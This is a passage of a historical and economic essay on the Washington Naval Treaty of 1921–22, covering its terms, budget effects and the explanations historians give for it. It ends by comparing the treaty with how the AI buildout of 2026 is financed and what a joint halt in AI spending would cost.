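Most people who considered naval limits in 1921 expected a much less ambitious agreement. According to Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, the General Board, the American navy's senior advisory body, proposed letting the British and American battle fleets grow to 1,000,000 tons each and the Japanese to 600,000. That was the 5:5:3 ratio the treaty adopted, at nearly twice the tonnage. Britain expected to build at least eight new ships, and Japan's naval leaders considered cutting their plan to an eight-six or eight-four fleet. Maurer calls such an outcome a "managed build-up" and thinks it was much more likely than the cuts Hughes proposed. The powers would have settled their relative strength but still had to pay for most of the ships.

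Hughes started from existing ships and listed the ones to be destroyed, which left much less to interpret than Borah's original proposal to halve building over five years. Under that proposal, the governments would have had to argue about what to count and when. All three powers were also to give up ships under the same agreement, so none had to go first as Britain had in 1919.

The powers could check most of what they had agreed. Building a capital ship took years in a large shipyard, so a government that broke the agreement would probably be caught well before it had a usable ship. In Harding and Hughes, the American plan required each power to tell the others when it authorised, laid down and completed a replacement ship, and when it scrapped the old one. The plan also banned making parts in advance, buying warships abroad, and disposing of warships in a way that let them join another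 navy.

A ship's weight was harder to check. Braisted recounts that in 1927 the Americans learned Britain had used a different definition of a ton, and that its capital ships came to 604,000 tons by the treaty's definition. The discrepancy was awkward for a treaty based on ratios, but it did not conceal any ships.

Fixing relative strength caused the most trouble with Japan. Kato accepted the plan in principle within days, as The Spectator reported, but he wanted a ratio above 60 per cent. In the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan*, Hughes told his ambassador to do "the utmost" to dissuade the Japanese government from seeking a higher ratio. Kato consulted the navy's leaders at home, who replied, according to Costlow, that they considered 70 per cent essential but that the conference must not fail, because Japan obviously "cannot compete with the United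 States numerically". Kato later defended the lower figure on similar grounds. He thought that Japan, being so much poorer than Britain and the United States, would gain by keeping them "tied down" to any fixed ratio.

The timing also helped. Maurer estimates that after another year, five more battleships and two battle cruisers would probably have been over half built and three other battleships nearly complete. Japan expected to finish the *Tosa* and the *Kaga* in 1922.

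The dispute over the *Mutsu* suggests how hard these ships would then have been to give up. Kato told Hughes and Balfour on 2 December that she had steamed 500 miles and was about to join the fleet, and that he could hardly justify scrapping her to the Japanese public. Japan kept her, and as a result Britain and the United States gained four more ships between them. A conference in 1923 might have had to deal with several such ships.

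### A bargain over bases

Kato still needed a concession to justify accepting 60 per cent. On 1 December 1921 he suggested to Balfour that the powers stop fortifying their Pacific islands, and the next day he asked Hughes for advice on how to justify the ratio to the Japanese people. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a 1936 State Department meeting at which an official read out the minutes of the talk with Hughes. Kato said that news of fortifications on the American islands had always alarmed Japan, and that it would help if the United States agreed not to strengthen Guam, the Philippines or Hawaii. Japan, he said, would leave Formosa, the Pescadores and Oshima as they were.

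Hughes at first doubted that Americans would give up the right to fortify their own territory. His idea was to let either the United States or Japan build fortifications after warning the other, which could then withdraw from the naval treaty. He soon agreed to consider a freeze on fortifications, but only if Japan accepted the American naval plan and the Four-Power Treaty on the Pacific islands, and the limits applied to all the powers in that treaty. The final article left the United States free to develop Hawaii and Britain free to develop Singapore.

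Japan gained a good deal from this. The American fleet would have to cross 7,000 miles of ocean to reach the Philippines, and without a major base there it could not easily repair or supply its ships. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties*, an attack on the treaty written in April 1922 and reproduced by Teaching American History, called the result "an unprecedented naval victory" for Japan and described the argument over 60 or 70 per cent as "a cloud of dust" to hide the real aim. But from his remarks in the minutes, Kato seems more to have been looking for a way to accept a ratio he disliked.

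The United States gave up the right to build Pacific bases that it had shown little sign of funding. In Goldstein and Maurer, William Braisted writes that the navy had never obtained enough money for a main base at Guam or in the Philippines. An admiral at the 1936 meeting said that the country had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them, and that it was absurd to talk of doing so now. The treaty expired at the end of that year, leaving Congress free to fund a base on Guam. According to Time's *National Defense*, the House of Representatives refused to do so in 1939 after three days of angry debate.

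American naval officers still had reason to object, because the promise prevented the United States from building a base if relations with Japan worsened. Planners had to consider towing floating docks across the Pacific, and the largest would take 18 months to build. How much this weakened the fleet depends on which officers' estimates one accepts. In February 1920 the Chief of Naval Operations said that the lack of good bases meant the United States needed a navy one and a half times as large as Japan's. The treaty allowed one and two-thirds times Japan's strength, which was more than he had said was necessary but less than the General Board, which had wanted twice Japan's strength.

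This concession cost the three treasuries unusually little. Japan got some protection against the American fleet without building more battleships, and Congress did not have to vote any money.

### What the three powers saved

Naval budgets fell by similar proportions in the first year after the conference. The final column compares each fall with the government's total spending the year before, including debt interest.

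| | Year before | First year after | Fall in naval budget | Fall as a share of all government spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, estimates for 1921–22 and 1922–23 | £82.5 million | £64.9 million | 21% | About 2% |
| United States, main naval acts for fiscal 1922 and 1923 | $410 million | Just under $300 million | About 27% | About 3% |
| Japan, actual spending in 1921–22 and 1922–23 | ¥484 million | ¥374 million | 23% | About 7% |

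The relief was greatest in Japan, where naval spending fell again in 1923–24, to ¥275 million. That was 43 per cent less than two years earlier, and the difference equalled 14 per cent of the whole state budget of 1921–22.

The treaty caused only part of these reductions, since all three governments were already looking for naval savings before they signed it.

The money that the powers avoided spending between 1922 and 1925 is harder to measure but probably mattered more. Asquith had estimated that Britain's four battle cruisers would cost about £30 million. The two smaller battleships that Britain built instead would have cost just over £12 million at the *Rodney*'s price, a saving of nearly £18 million over several years, not counting the four further ships the Admiralty wanted. The United States avoided a large part of the $330 million to $660 million it might have needed to finish its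 fleet. If Japan had built two ships a year at the *Hood*'s price, four years' work would have cost about ¥480 million, almost as much as its entire navy cost in 1921–22. Its actual saving was smaller, because it turned two of the hulls into aircraft carriers.

### From battleships to cruisers

In March 1922, on his way home from Washington, Kato told a Japanese newspaper by wireless that the world was wrong to think the agreement meant a great financial saving, according to Taranaki Daily News' *The Naval Holiday* (1922). He said the powers would probably start a new race in submarines and auxiliaries, the smaller ships that supported the battle fleet, and would then need another conference.

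Hughes had tried to prevent this. His plan would have limited Britain and the United States each to 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers combined and 90,000 tons of submarines, and Japan to 270,000 and 54,000 tons. France would not accept limits on smaller ships, and navies then built cruisers up to the treaty's maximum of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Costlow cites the historian Asada Sadao's finding that the Japanese navy meant its heavy cruisers to substitute for battleships.

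By 1927, according to Braisted, the British Empire was building 13 of these large cruisers and Japan was building or planning eight. Congress had authorised eight in 1924, but the United States had laid down only two. At the maximum weight, the 13 British cruisers would displace 130,000 tons, about as much as three of the four battle cruisers that Britain had cancelled. Japan's eight would displace 80,000 tons, just over a quarter of the capital-ship tonnage it had under construction in November 1921. Tonnage is only a rough guide to cost, but these figures support Maurer's view that the cruiser race was much cheaper than the one the treaty had stopped. The United States and Japan also spent money modernising their old battleships, which the treaty allowed within limits.

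Kato was therefore wrong about the first few years, when his own navy's spending fell by more than two-fifths, but right about what would follow. The three powers met at Geneva in 1927 but failed to agree on limits for cruisers. Britain wanted at least 70 to protect its trade routes, while the Americans refused to accept a total above 400,000 tons. Congress then paid for more cruisers, and by February 1929 the United States had 33 built, building or authorised, 23 of them with 8-inch guns.

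Some Americans thought this was too little and too late. A wartime U.S. Senate document quotes a senator's claim that the other four treaty powers had built or authorised 400 naval vessels between 1922 and 1930, and the United States 11. He added four navies together and counted small craft the same as large ones. His American figure must also have left out some ships that Congress had authorised, since there were more than 11 heavy cruisers alone. Britain, the United States and Japan finally agreed on cruiser limits in London in 1930.

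## Money, moral revulsion or strategy

Historians have explained the Five-Power Treaty in three main ways: the powers could not afford their new fleets, the war had turned their people against armaments, or the treaty's terms made the powers safer. Each explanation has good evidence behind it, but each must also account for why Britain, the United States and Japan failed to agree in 1919, agreed in 1922 and went back to building in the 1930s.

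### The case for money

All three governments wanted to spend less, which Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1994) calls a principal reason for the conference. In Goldstein and Maurer, Brian McKercher makes a similar case for Britain, which came out of the war with large debts, damaged trade and about two million soldiers to demobilise. Cutting the navy was an easy way to balance the budget, and the savings could fund social programmes or keep taxes down.

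British ministers worried about money in private as well as in their speeches. Churchill told his colleagues that it would be "a ghastly state of affairs" to drift into naval rivalry with the United States, which could take command of the Pacific if it chose to "put up the money and persevere". Lord Curzon, the Foreign Secretary, worried about the war debt and reminded Churchill that if Britain kept building ships and maintained its alliance with Japan, the Americans could say, "please at least pay interest, and arrears of interest, on your debt". On the eve of the conference, the cabinet noted that the debt, though not on the agenda, had an important bearing on the talks.

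Money also affected British diplomacy in Asia. Lord Jellicoe had estimated that the Pacific fleet he wanted would cost £14 million a year to run, not counting its bases and fuel stores. That was about a sixth of the naval estimates for 1921–22. According to the historian Erik Goldstein, the Committee of Imperial Defence advised renewing the alliance with Japan partly to postpone such spending.

In Japan, Kato Tomosaburo admitted he was at his wit's end over the cost of the fleet. Moderate, pro-democracy politicians accepted naval cuts because they thought an arms race would heavily burden the economy, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

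Fanning accepts that the United States could afford a naval race and that Japan and probably Britain could not. He calls the navy the largest single expense in the American budget, but interest on the war debt cost more than twice as much. A financial explanation of the American cuts therefore has to be that voters preferred to keep the money.

### The campaigns against war

The American Foreign Relations encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Disarmament* begins with the scale of death and destruction in the war, which led the American public and government to look for ways to prevent another. McKercher describes the same mood in Britain. The Union of Democratic Control, a pressure group, had since 1914 blamed the war on secret diplomacy and reliance on arms, and the slaughter in France and Flanders seemed to prove it right. Many people saw no reason to keep paying for a large navy if this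 had been the war to end all wars.

According to its archive, the American Women's Committee for World Disarmament was founded in March 1921 to direct public pressure at the president and Congress for an international conference and smaller military appropriations. On Easter Sunday, 27 March, a mass meeting in Washington asked Harding to call the powers together, while women held similar meetings in fifteen states. *Harding Asked to Call Powers to Conference*, a newspaper report of the day, says the reformer Florence Kelley called it a spontaneous uprising of women on the first Easter "on which they have had power". American women had won the vote nationwide the previous August.

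That spring Harding received the League of Women Voters and the disarmament committee on the same day. *No Reduction of Armaments* reports that, by the women's account, he planned no steps towards an agreement until the country was technically at peace. The Senate had rejected the Treaty of Versailles, so the United States was still formally at war with Germany.

In June a delegation brought Harding a petition signed by 20,503 Protestant, Catholic and Jewish clergymen, who said the time was ripe for a conference. According to Star (Christchurch)'s *Harding and Disarmament* (1921), he replied that he favoured the principle but could not move swiftly, and that American steps would depend on other governments. About two weeks later he sent his first invitations.

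The petition probably did not decide the date. In those two weeks the House accepted Borah's amendment, and Curzon was sounding out the American ambassador in London about a conference on the Pacific. Harding had good reason to act before Congress or the British took the credit. But the churches and women's groups had helped make a conference so popular that hardly anyone in Congress would vote against one.

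They had less influence on spending. Congress voted almost unanimously for talks but also funded another year's work on the ships. Petitions kept coming after the naval bill became law. On 10 August, according to the Congressional Record, Senator Ladd presented a resolution from a women's club in Williston, North Dakota. It opposed any further increase in military and naval spending and asked for a conference, which Harding had already called. Organised veterans did not always support the same cause. That day the Senate also received a protest against Japanese immigration from the Washington State convention of the American Legion, the veterans' association.

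The campaigners may have mattered more once the conference had begun. On 11 November the National Council of Women, in its *Resolutions by the Delegates of the Biennial Session* (1921), thanked Harding on behalf of ten million organised women. That was the council's claimed membership, and far fewer people had taken part in any campaign. On 11 December the social reformer Jane Addams led 500 women with torches past the White House to the building where the conference committees met, according to The Washington Herald's *Parade of 500 Women Climax of Peace Plea* (1921). The journalist Ida Tarbell recalled in *Peacemakers—Blessed and Otherwise* that people all around her were saying the conference would end war.

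Hughes took this mood seriously. According to Raza (2022), he told reporters that his hardest task was keeping in proper contact with public opinion without causing suspicion or giving away secrets. He turned the public's hopes to his advantage by announcing his plan in public on the first day of the conference. In Goldstein and Maurer, Thomas Buckley argues that the speech made it difficult, though not impossible, for Britain and Japan to reject the plan outright. Ernest May writes in the foreword that the admirals were powerless against the plan's instant popularity. Revulsion at the war therefore helps explain how such deep cuts survived the negotiations, even if it did not determine what each country gave up.

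### The case for strategy

The strategic explanation begins before the war. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) traces Britain's naval weakness to its relative industrial decline. By 1913 Britain produced only a quarter as much steel as the United States. By 1909 the Admiralty had recognised that it could not compete with Germany and the United States together in building warships. Since 1902 Britain had relied on an alliance with Japan to protect British interests in East Asia while the main British fleet stayed near home.

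By 1921 the alliance was up for renewal, and Hughes objected to renewing it in any form. Canada shared a 3,000-mile border with the United States that nobody could defend, and did not want Britain tied to America's most likely enemy. But Balfour warned the dominion leaders that summer that by dropping Japan, Britain might "turn a faithful friend into a very formidable enemy" when it was unprepared to meet an attack. The Four-Power Treaty ended the alliance without isolating Japan.

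The naval terms gave each country something it wanted. John Maurer, in Goldstein and Maurer, argues that Britain met the most important American demands by accepting equality in capital ships and giving up its alliance with Japan. In return the United States abandoned a programme that would have put its battle fleet ahead of Britain's by the mid-1920s. Japan got the freeze on Pacific bases. Hall thinks the naval treaties let Britain give up its supremacy gracefully, with hardly anyone noticing, because it could call the result parity.

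Memories of the naval race with Germany made these terms more attractive. At the Paris peace conference in 1919, Edward House told Lloyd George that a naval rivalry would put Britain and the United States where Britain and Germany had once been, and Lloyd George agreed. In January 1921 Sir William Tyrrell of the Foreign Office wrote to House that the American case for a big navy reminded him of "the Tirpitz crowd", the supporters of the admiral who built the German fleet. Jan Smuts, the South African prime minister, thought an arms race against America would be "the most fateful mistake of all".

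Churchill's change of mind suggests how much foreign shipbuilding mattered. In August 1919 he argued that Britain could stop work on all major warships. In February 1921, in a letter to Balfour, he called for about four capital ships a year for four or five years, modelled on his 1912 programme against Germany. Britain's finances had not improved since 1919 and the slump had begun, but the American and Japanese ships were a year and a half closer to completion.

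Japan compromised for both strategic and commercial reasons. In Goldstein and Maurer, David Armstrong examines the Nine-Power Treaty, a separate agreement at Washington to respect China's independence. The Chinese had boycotted Japanese goods after the Treaty of Versailles gave Japan the former German rights in Shantung, and the lost trade hurt Japan when its wartime boom collapsed. Shidehara Kijuro, one of the Japanese delegates, believed that Japan would gain more from trade and investment than from taking territory. This required good relations with the United States, with which Japanese trade was growing quickly. Economic pressure therefore worked partly by changing what Japanese leaders thought would make their country secure.

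### Politics at home

Roger Dingman, in *Power in the Pacific* (1976), looked at the same decisions from inside each government. He concluded that the United States shaped its proposal "primarily for domestic political reasons", a judgment Maurer quotes with approval. Harding needed an offer that would satisfy voters who wanted limits and would put the blame on foreigners if it failed.

Domestic politics also mattered in Tokyo and London. Fanning argues that Prime Minister Hara Takashi hoped a naval agreement would bring his cabinet closer to the admirals and reduce the army's power to meddle in foreign policy. Japan's constitution allowed the armed services to appeal directly to the emperor, so a prime minister needed allies among them. Fanning also writes that the politician Ozaki Yukio's campaign in the press and the Diet persuaded more Japanese politicians to call for talks. McKercher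 makes the strongest claim, that domestic politics shaped British naval limitation policy in the 1920s "almost exclusively".

Dingman's finding is largely compatible with the other explanations. It helps to explain why Hughes's offer was so large and so public, but not why Britain and Japan found it acceptable. Voters and legislators also had their own reasons, mostly about taxes, the war or the danger from other countries.

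### What had changed since 1919

Britain and the United States already had heavy debts when Lloyd George tried to get a naval agreement from Wilson in the spring of 1919. The talks failed, as did Lord Grey's mission later that year, so debt alone was not enough to produce a treaty.

The failure counts equally against the moral explanation. The fighting had ended only months earlier, and Wilson sincerely wanted peace. He had made the reduction of armaments one of his Fourteen Points, the peace programme he announced in 1918. Yet Fanning finds that he was unwilling to make large cuts in his own navy, because he thought the League of Nations would need it.

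Over the next two years, the slump made taxes harder to bear, and newspapers and voters in Britain turned against government waste. Harding replaced Wilson, and the Senate's rejection of the League removed Wilson's main reason for keeping a large fleet. In 1919 Lloyd George had insisted on keeping the British navy ahead of the American one, but from March 1920 Britain's official policy was only to match the strongest other navy.

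So much changed at once that nobody can say exactly how much the slump contributed to the treaty. But no amount of economic pressure would have produced it while Britain insisted on superiority and the United States demanded equality. Maurer calls Britain's concession of equality a precondition for an understanding. The slump may have made that concession easier, but British ministers had announced the new standard before the post-war boom ended.

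### An offer from the country that could pay

The American government was running a large surplus when Hughes offered to scrap more tonnage than any other power, so inability to pay cannot have been the American motive, though unwillingness to pay could have been. As early as the start of 1921, the British official Tyrrell noted that the new American administration would face pressure for cuts much like Britain's, and that Britain could take advantage of it. He thought the American fleet would remain on paper unless the Middle West came to believe in sea power.

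The offer is also hard to explain by strategy alone. The United States was on course to have the most modern battle fleet in the world, and its General Board wanted to finish the ships. A government that cared only about relative strength would have finished them. Harding's administration gave up a likely lead because it doubted that Congress would keep paying for the ships, and because it could get parity and the end of the Anglo-Japanese alliance in exchange.

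Only the country with the most ships under construction could make such an offer. Britain's halt in 1919 had no effect on the United States or Japan, partly because Britain had little new building left to trade. Churchill saw this when he wrote that the Americans had "a great deal to give and a great deal more to withhold".

### The same powers in a worse depression

The Great Depression was much deeper than the slump of 1920–21, but it did not lead to deeper naval cuts. The three powers agreed on cruisers in London in 1930, soon after the Depression began, but Fanning finds that as it worsened, more and more countries lost interest in disarmament. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and then demanded a larger navy than the treaties allowed. Naval limitation ended in 1936, and Japan then built the *Yamato* class, battleships far bigger than the treaty limit of 35,000 tons. Britain and the United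 States also rearmed, though Goldstein and Maurer think they were too slow.

This is strong evidence against any general rule that hard times force governments to disarm. In Japan, they may even have had the opposite effect. Armstrong argues that the collapse of world trade after 1929 destroyed Shidehara's case for a conciliatory policy, because the economic benefits he had promised never arrived. Army officers who had always said that only force would secure Japan's future now had a better argument. A shortage of money had encouraged Japanese leaders to cooperate with their trading partners in 1921, but ten years later trade no longer seemed to offer a solution.

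The comparison is imperfect because by the 1930s the Japanese government had much less control over its army, Chinese nationalists threatened Japan's position in Manchuria, and Germany and the Soviet Union were growing stronger. But these are all differences in politics and security, so they support the view that strategy decides whether a government short of money cuts its fleet.

Moral revulsion also looks like a weaker explanation in this light. Many people in Britain and the United States still hated war in the 1930s, and their feelings may have delayed rearmament in both countries, but they could not keep Japan in the treaty. An agreement among three powers needed the consent of all three governments, and Japan's peace movement had little influence over its armed forces.

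### Would the building have stopped anyway?

In *Calculated Risks* (1987), a study of arms control, Bruce Berkowitz suggested that the Washington treaty "may have been, in reality, irrelevant". He argued that politics in each country already ruled out heavy spending on arms, so limits would have emerged without a formal agreement. The strategist Colin Gray later used the treaty to argue that arms control works only when nobody needs it.

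In Goldstein and Maurer, Maurer replies that Berkowitz was reading the experience of American and Soviet nuclear negotiations back into the 1920s. He points out that the earlier talks had failed, and so did the Geneva conference of 1927. He thinks Britain was ready to build, that Harding meant to use a failed conference to revive the American programme, and that a treaty allowing many of the new ships was more likely than the one Hughes obtained.

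The size of the plans indicates roughly how much shipbuilding domestic politics would have had to prevent. The table counts only post-Jutland capital ships, and the forecast comes from statistics the Admiralty prepared for the British delegation.

| | Finished, being built or on order, November 1921 | Admiralty forecast for 1928 | Finished by 1928 under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 | 24 | 3 |
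| Britain | 5 | 13 | 3 |
| Japan | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 53 | 8 |

The Admiralty's forecast is too high to be a fair guide, because the Admiralty wanted new ships and so had good reason to expect the worst. Its American figure is also well above the 16 ships of the 1916 programme, so the Admiralty must have assumed another programme or counted some older ships as modern. The November 1921 figures are a better starting point. Twenty-six ships were then unfinished or on order, and the treaty allowed the powers to complete only five, including the two smaller battleships that Britain built in place of its four battle cruisers. The treaty made no difference only if budget cuts alone would have eliminated the other 21.

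Berkowitz is probably right that the powers would not have built everything they planned. Japan cut its naval estimate by a fifth before it signed any agreement, and American construction money would have taken years to finish the fleet. But his argument fails when it moves from less building to no building, because a government that cannot afford 16 ships may still build six or eight. Maurer estimates that the *Colorado*, the *Washington* and the *West Virginia* could have been ready within another 18 months, and Congress would have found it hard to abandon ships so close to completion.

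Maurer's evidence that Britain was ready to build is strong for the four battle cruisers, which the Admiralty had ordered, but much weaker for the eight or twelve ships that the navy wanted. Lloyd George told friends that he would "pawn his shirt rather than allow America to dominate the seas", but that was easy to say in private, and he had spent the previous winter looking for reasons not to build.

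Maurer also takes Lloyd George's decision to stay at home as a sign that he expected the conference to fail. This is weak evidence, since he was in the middle of critical negotiations over Ireland, and in early October the cabinet had still supported his going. Even if he was pessimistic, we can infer little from that about what Britain would have done after a failure.

The claim about Harding is much better documented. Lodge's diary and Harding's words to his advisers leave little doubt that he hoped to win support for the ships if other powers refused his offer. But these sources show only what he intended. Even if the other powers had refused, Congress might have funded the ships for one or two years but not for five.

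The two historians are also partly answering different questions. Berkowitz considers what would have happened with no treaty, while Maurer considers a weaker treaty, a "managed build-up" in which the powers would have agreed to finish many of their ships. Maurer's evidence for this is good, because naval leaders in all three countries had expected to keep building under any agreement. It shows that Hughes's deep cuts were not inevitable, but not how far an unregulated race would have gone.

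Failure of the conference would also have affected alliances. According to Maurer, by early 1921 British leaders were prepared both to build capital ships and to renew the alliance with Japan. The historian Corelli Barnett later argued that this would have been the better course, and called the conference "one of the major catastrophes of English history". But renewing the alliance would have given American supporters of a big navy their strongest argument yet, because the two fleets that worried them would have been allied. Congress might then have voted money that it was reluctant to provide in 1921. Without a treaty, the most likely result would have been a slower and smaller naval race than the admirals planned, with worse relations among the three powers.

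### Lower taxes and no more war

Buckley thinks most Americans cared more about tax relief than about preventing war. He may be right, but there were no opinion polls, and the people who signed petitions and attended meetings in 1921 usually asked for both.

At the Easter meeting in Washington, for example, Representative Frear of Wisconsin complained that the naval bill sent to the Senate that winter, which had since lapsed, would have cost every American family $25. The act that Congress finally passed came to about $17 for each of the country's roughly 24 million families. Borah told the same audience that ending naval competition would reduce taxes, restore faith in government and improve relations abroad. He also called the supporters of more armaments patrons of Bolshevism, because he thought the tax burden was breaking the ties between people and their governments.

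The women's club in North Dakota objected to military spending and requested a conference in the same resolution. The General Committee on the Limitation of Armament, which said it spoke for millions of Americans, said that arms limits would save the great nations from financial collapse. It called this "a long step forward" but said "it is not peace", because the causes of war lay deeper, in economic need, greed and the fear of attack.

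These campaigners saw battleships as an expensive preparation for the kind of war they never wanted to see again. A voter who agreed could want fewer battleships both to save money and to prevent war, and a politician could appeal to both motives in the same speech. It therefore makes little sense to ask how much of the public pressure came from each, but together they made a conference almost impossible for Congress to oppose.

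Few of the campaigners wanted the United States to disarm alone. William Jennings Bryan, a former Secretary of State, sent the Easter meeting a telegram in favour of disarming by agreement if possible and by example if necessary. The speaker from the American Federation of Labor disagreed, saying the country could not disarm while other nations were armed. Borah said he did not want to leave the country insecure either, and asked for an agreement that would "bring security without bringing bankruptcy".

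## Restraint when AI spending is expected to pay

Battleships earned no income for the governments that built them. Taxpayers paid for each ship and then for its crew, fuel and repairs, so the three governments saved money without losing revenue when they stopped building together. Artificial intelligence (AI) is different because private companies pay for most of it and expect to make a profit. If they are right, a joint halt would cost them income, and lack of money would be a much weaker reason to agree to one than it was in 1921.

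### Who pays for AI

Four American companies do much of the spending: Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, and Facebook's owner Meta. Their capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets, goes mainly on data centres and the chips inside them. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a blogger's tally of company results, puts their combined plans for 2026 at $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. Between July and September they spent 84 per cent more than in the same quarter of 2025.

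| | Capital expenditure, July–September 2026 | Planned for all of 2026 | Bonds issued in 2026 | Bonds as a share of the year's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion | About $99 billion | 45% |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | About $80 billion | 40% |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion | None | 0% |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | $25 billion | 18% |
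| Total | $210.2 billion | $720–740 billion | About $204 billion | 28% |

Microsoft's finance chief gave the company's quarterly figure, which the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *微软最新财报出炉* (2026). The bond figures come from *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026). Brill manages bond portfolios at the investment firm Invesco, which may hold some of this debt.

The last column is only a rough guide to how much of the spending is financed by debt. It may be too high, because companies can use new bonds to repay old ones, or too low, because it leaves out money that separate companies borrow to build data centres for the four to rent. Not all the spending is on AI. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's total includes robots and satellites.

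The American economy produces over $30 trillion a year, so these plans come to between 2 and 2.5 per cent of it, though some of the money goes abroad. In 1921 the United States spent less than 1 per cent of its output on its navy, while Japan spent 3.3 per cent.

Most of the money still comes from the companies' own sales. Amazon (2026) reports that its operations brought in $168.3 billion over the twelve months to September, leaving it $42.4 billion short after capital spending. Its operations therefore covered about four-fifths of what it spent on property and equipment. Fitzgerald counts $62 billion left over for the year across the four companies, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

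Borrowing for advanced computing is growing quickly from a low base. Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), which covers the Federal Reserve's November 2026 examination of this borrowing, reports that companies had issued more than $680 billion of such debt by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This made up about 31 per cent of the year's borrowing by financially strong companies outside the finance industry, up from less than 6 per cent in 2023.

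Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that seven companies have made $3 trillion of AI commitments, such as leases and guarantees, that do not appear as debt on their balance sheets. Their recorded debt was much lower, at just over $800 billion by the middle of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

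Some of this debt will last much longer than the equipment. Rijo (2026), in *AI's debt bill*, notes that Meta has sold bonds that run to 2065 and Alphabet has sold a 100-year note. Alphabet expects its servers to be useful for six years, while Japan's navy allowed a battleship eight. Britain went on paying for shells it had fired in 1916, and if profits disappoint, these companies could similarly be paying interest on debt for chips they scrapped decades earlier.

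Governments also pay for some AI through research grants and military contracts, and the state does more to finance it in China than in the United States. Buying AI for the armed forces is much more like buying battleships, because the government does not expect the purchase to earn money.

### Profits made and profits expected

A company can report record profits while it runs out of cash, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. Alphabet told investors that about 65 per cent of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment. If nearly all of the quarter's $51.4 billion was for infrastructure, that equipment cost about $33 billion. Spread over six years, it will reduce reported profit by about $5.6 billion a year, but Alphabet has to pay for it much sooner. If the equipment becomes obsolete in four years, the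 true yearly cost is over $8 billion and today's profits are overstated.

With that caution, the companies that rent out computing power are already making money. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.4 billion a year earlier, and its sales grew 39 per cent. Sales at Azure, Microsoft's equivalent, rose 48 per cent to $33.2 billion, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). The 32 per cent increase in Microsoft's profit overstates the improvement, because its stake in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had cut profit by $3.1 billion a year earlier. Excluding that stake, profit rose 18 per cent.

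Meta is harder to judge. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, said "Our investments are paying off" in the results that Meta (2026) published in October. Revenue had risen 26 per cent, but operating profit had fallen 37 per cent, mainly because of a $9.9 billion legal settlement. The figures in Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) imply that operating profit would have risen about 11 per cent without the settlement. Nearly 98 per cent of revenue came from advertising. AI may well have helped Meta sell more advertisements, but the published totals do not show how much. Meta was still promising future profits from Muse, the AI product it launched that quarter. According to Fitzgerald, it expected to make Muse more than ten times cheaper to run within a year, and then to make money once sales were large enough.

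The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, almost three times the figure a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. On those figures, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put its revenue at the end of November at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. According to Axios (2026), its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts the full value of sales made through partners, which makes Anthropic's revenue look larger beside OpenAI's.

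The cloud companies' profits depend partly on customers like these. Amazon's new cloud agreements in the quarter included one with OpenAI. The Federal Reserve also described what Yicai calls "circular financing", in which chip designers and large cloud companies invest in smaller firms that then buy chips or computing power. When a customer pays its cloud bill with investors' money, the cloud company's profit is real but may not continue if the investors stop funding the customer.

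The evidence of returns among businesses that use AI is mixed. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 37 per cent of companies reported some effect of AI on their operating profit, about the same share as in its 2025 survey. Most companies had yet to report any gain in profit. The share does not measure the size of the effect, so the companies that do benefit could be benefiting much more than in 2025.

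The companies have kept investing despite this because they base their spending on what they expect to earn. Microsoft's business customers have signed contracts for $677 billion of future revenue, 73 per cent more than a year earlier. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects AWS to grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028 and to reach $1 trillion in yearly sales within five to ten years.

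AWS's sales are now running at $184 billion a year. Two years of 40 per cent growth would bring that to about $360 billion. Reaching $1 trillion in five years would take three more years of 40 per cent growth, while reaching it in ten would take only about 14 per cent a year after 2028. The slower growth is much more plausible, but Amazon would take much longer to recover the money it is spending now. D'Innocenzio reports that Amazon's shares fell 7 per cent after these results, as investors worried about the cash it was using.

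### What a halt would cost

Suppose a company can spend $100 billion on servers that will last six years, and its investors want a return of 10 per cent a year. The most it should pay for an income of y a year over that period is:

present value = y × (1 − 1.1⁻⁶) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 4.36 × y

The next table uses this formula to show what the company would save or lose by not buying the servers. The sums are invented for illustration.

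| Expected yearly income, after running costs | What that income is worth today | Effect of not spending the $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None, as with a battleship | $0 | Saves $100 billion |
| $15 billion | $65 billion | Saves $35 billion |
| $23 billion | $100 billion | About even |
| $30 billion | $131 billion | Loses $31 billion |

A finance minister in 1921 was always in the first row, because every battleship he did not build saved its full price, whatever anyone expected of the future. An AI company that expects $30 billion a year is in the last row and would lose money by stopping, even if all its rivals stopped too. In Richardson's arms-race equations, expected profit would act like a fall in the "fatigue and expense" term, which can keep a race from settling down.

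But the company's position in the table depends on a forecast. If it halves its expected income from $30 billion to $15 billion, stopping would save it $35 billion instead of costing it $31 billion, although the servers are the same. Agreement might therefore become much easier if expectations fell, even if the companies could still afford to pay.

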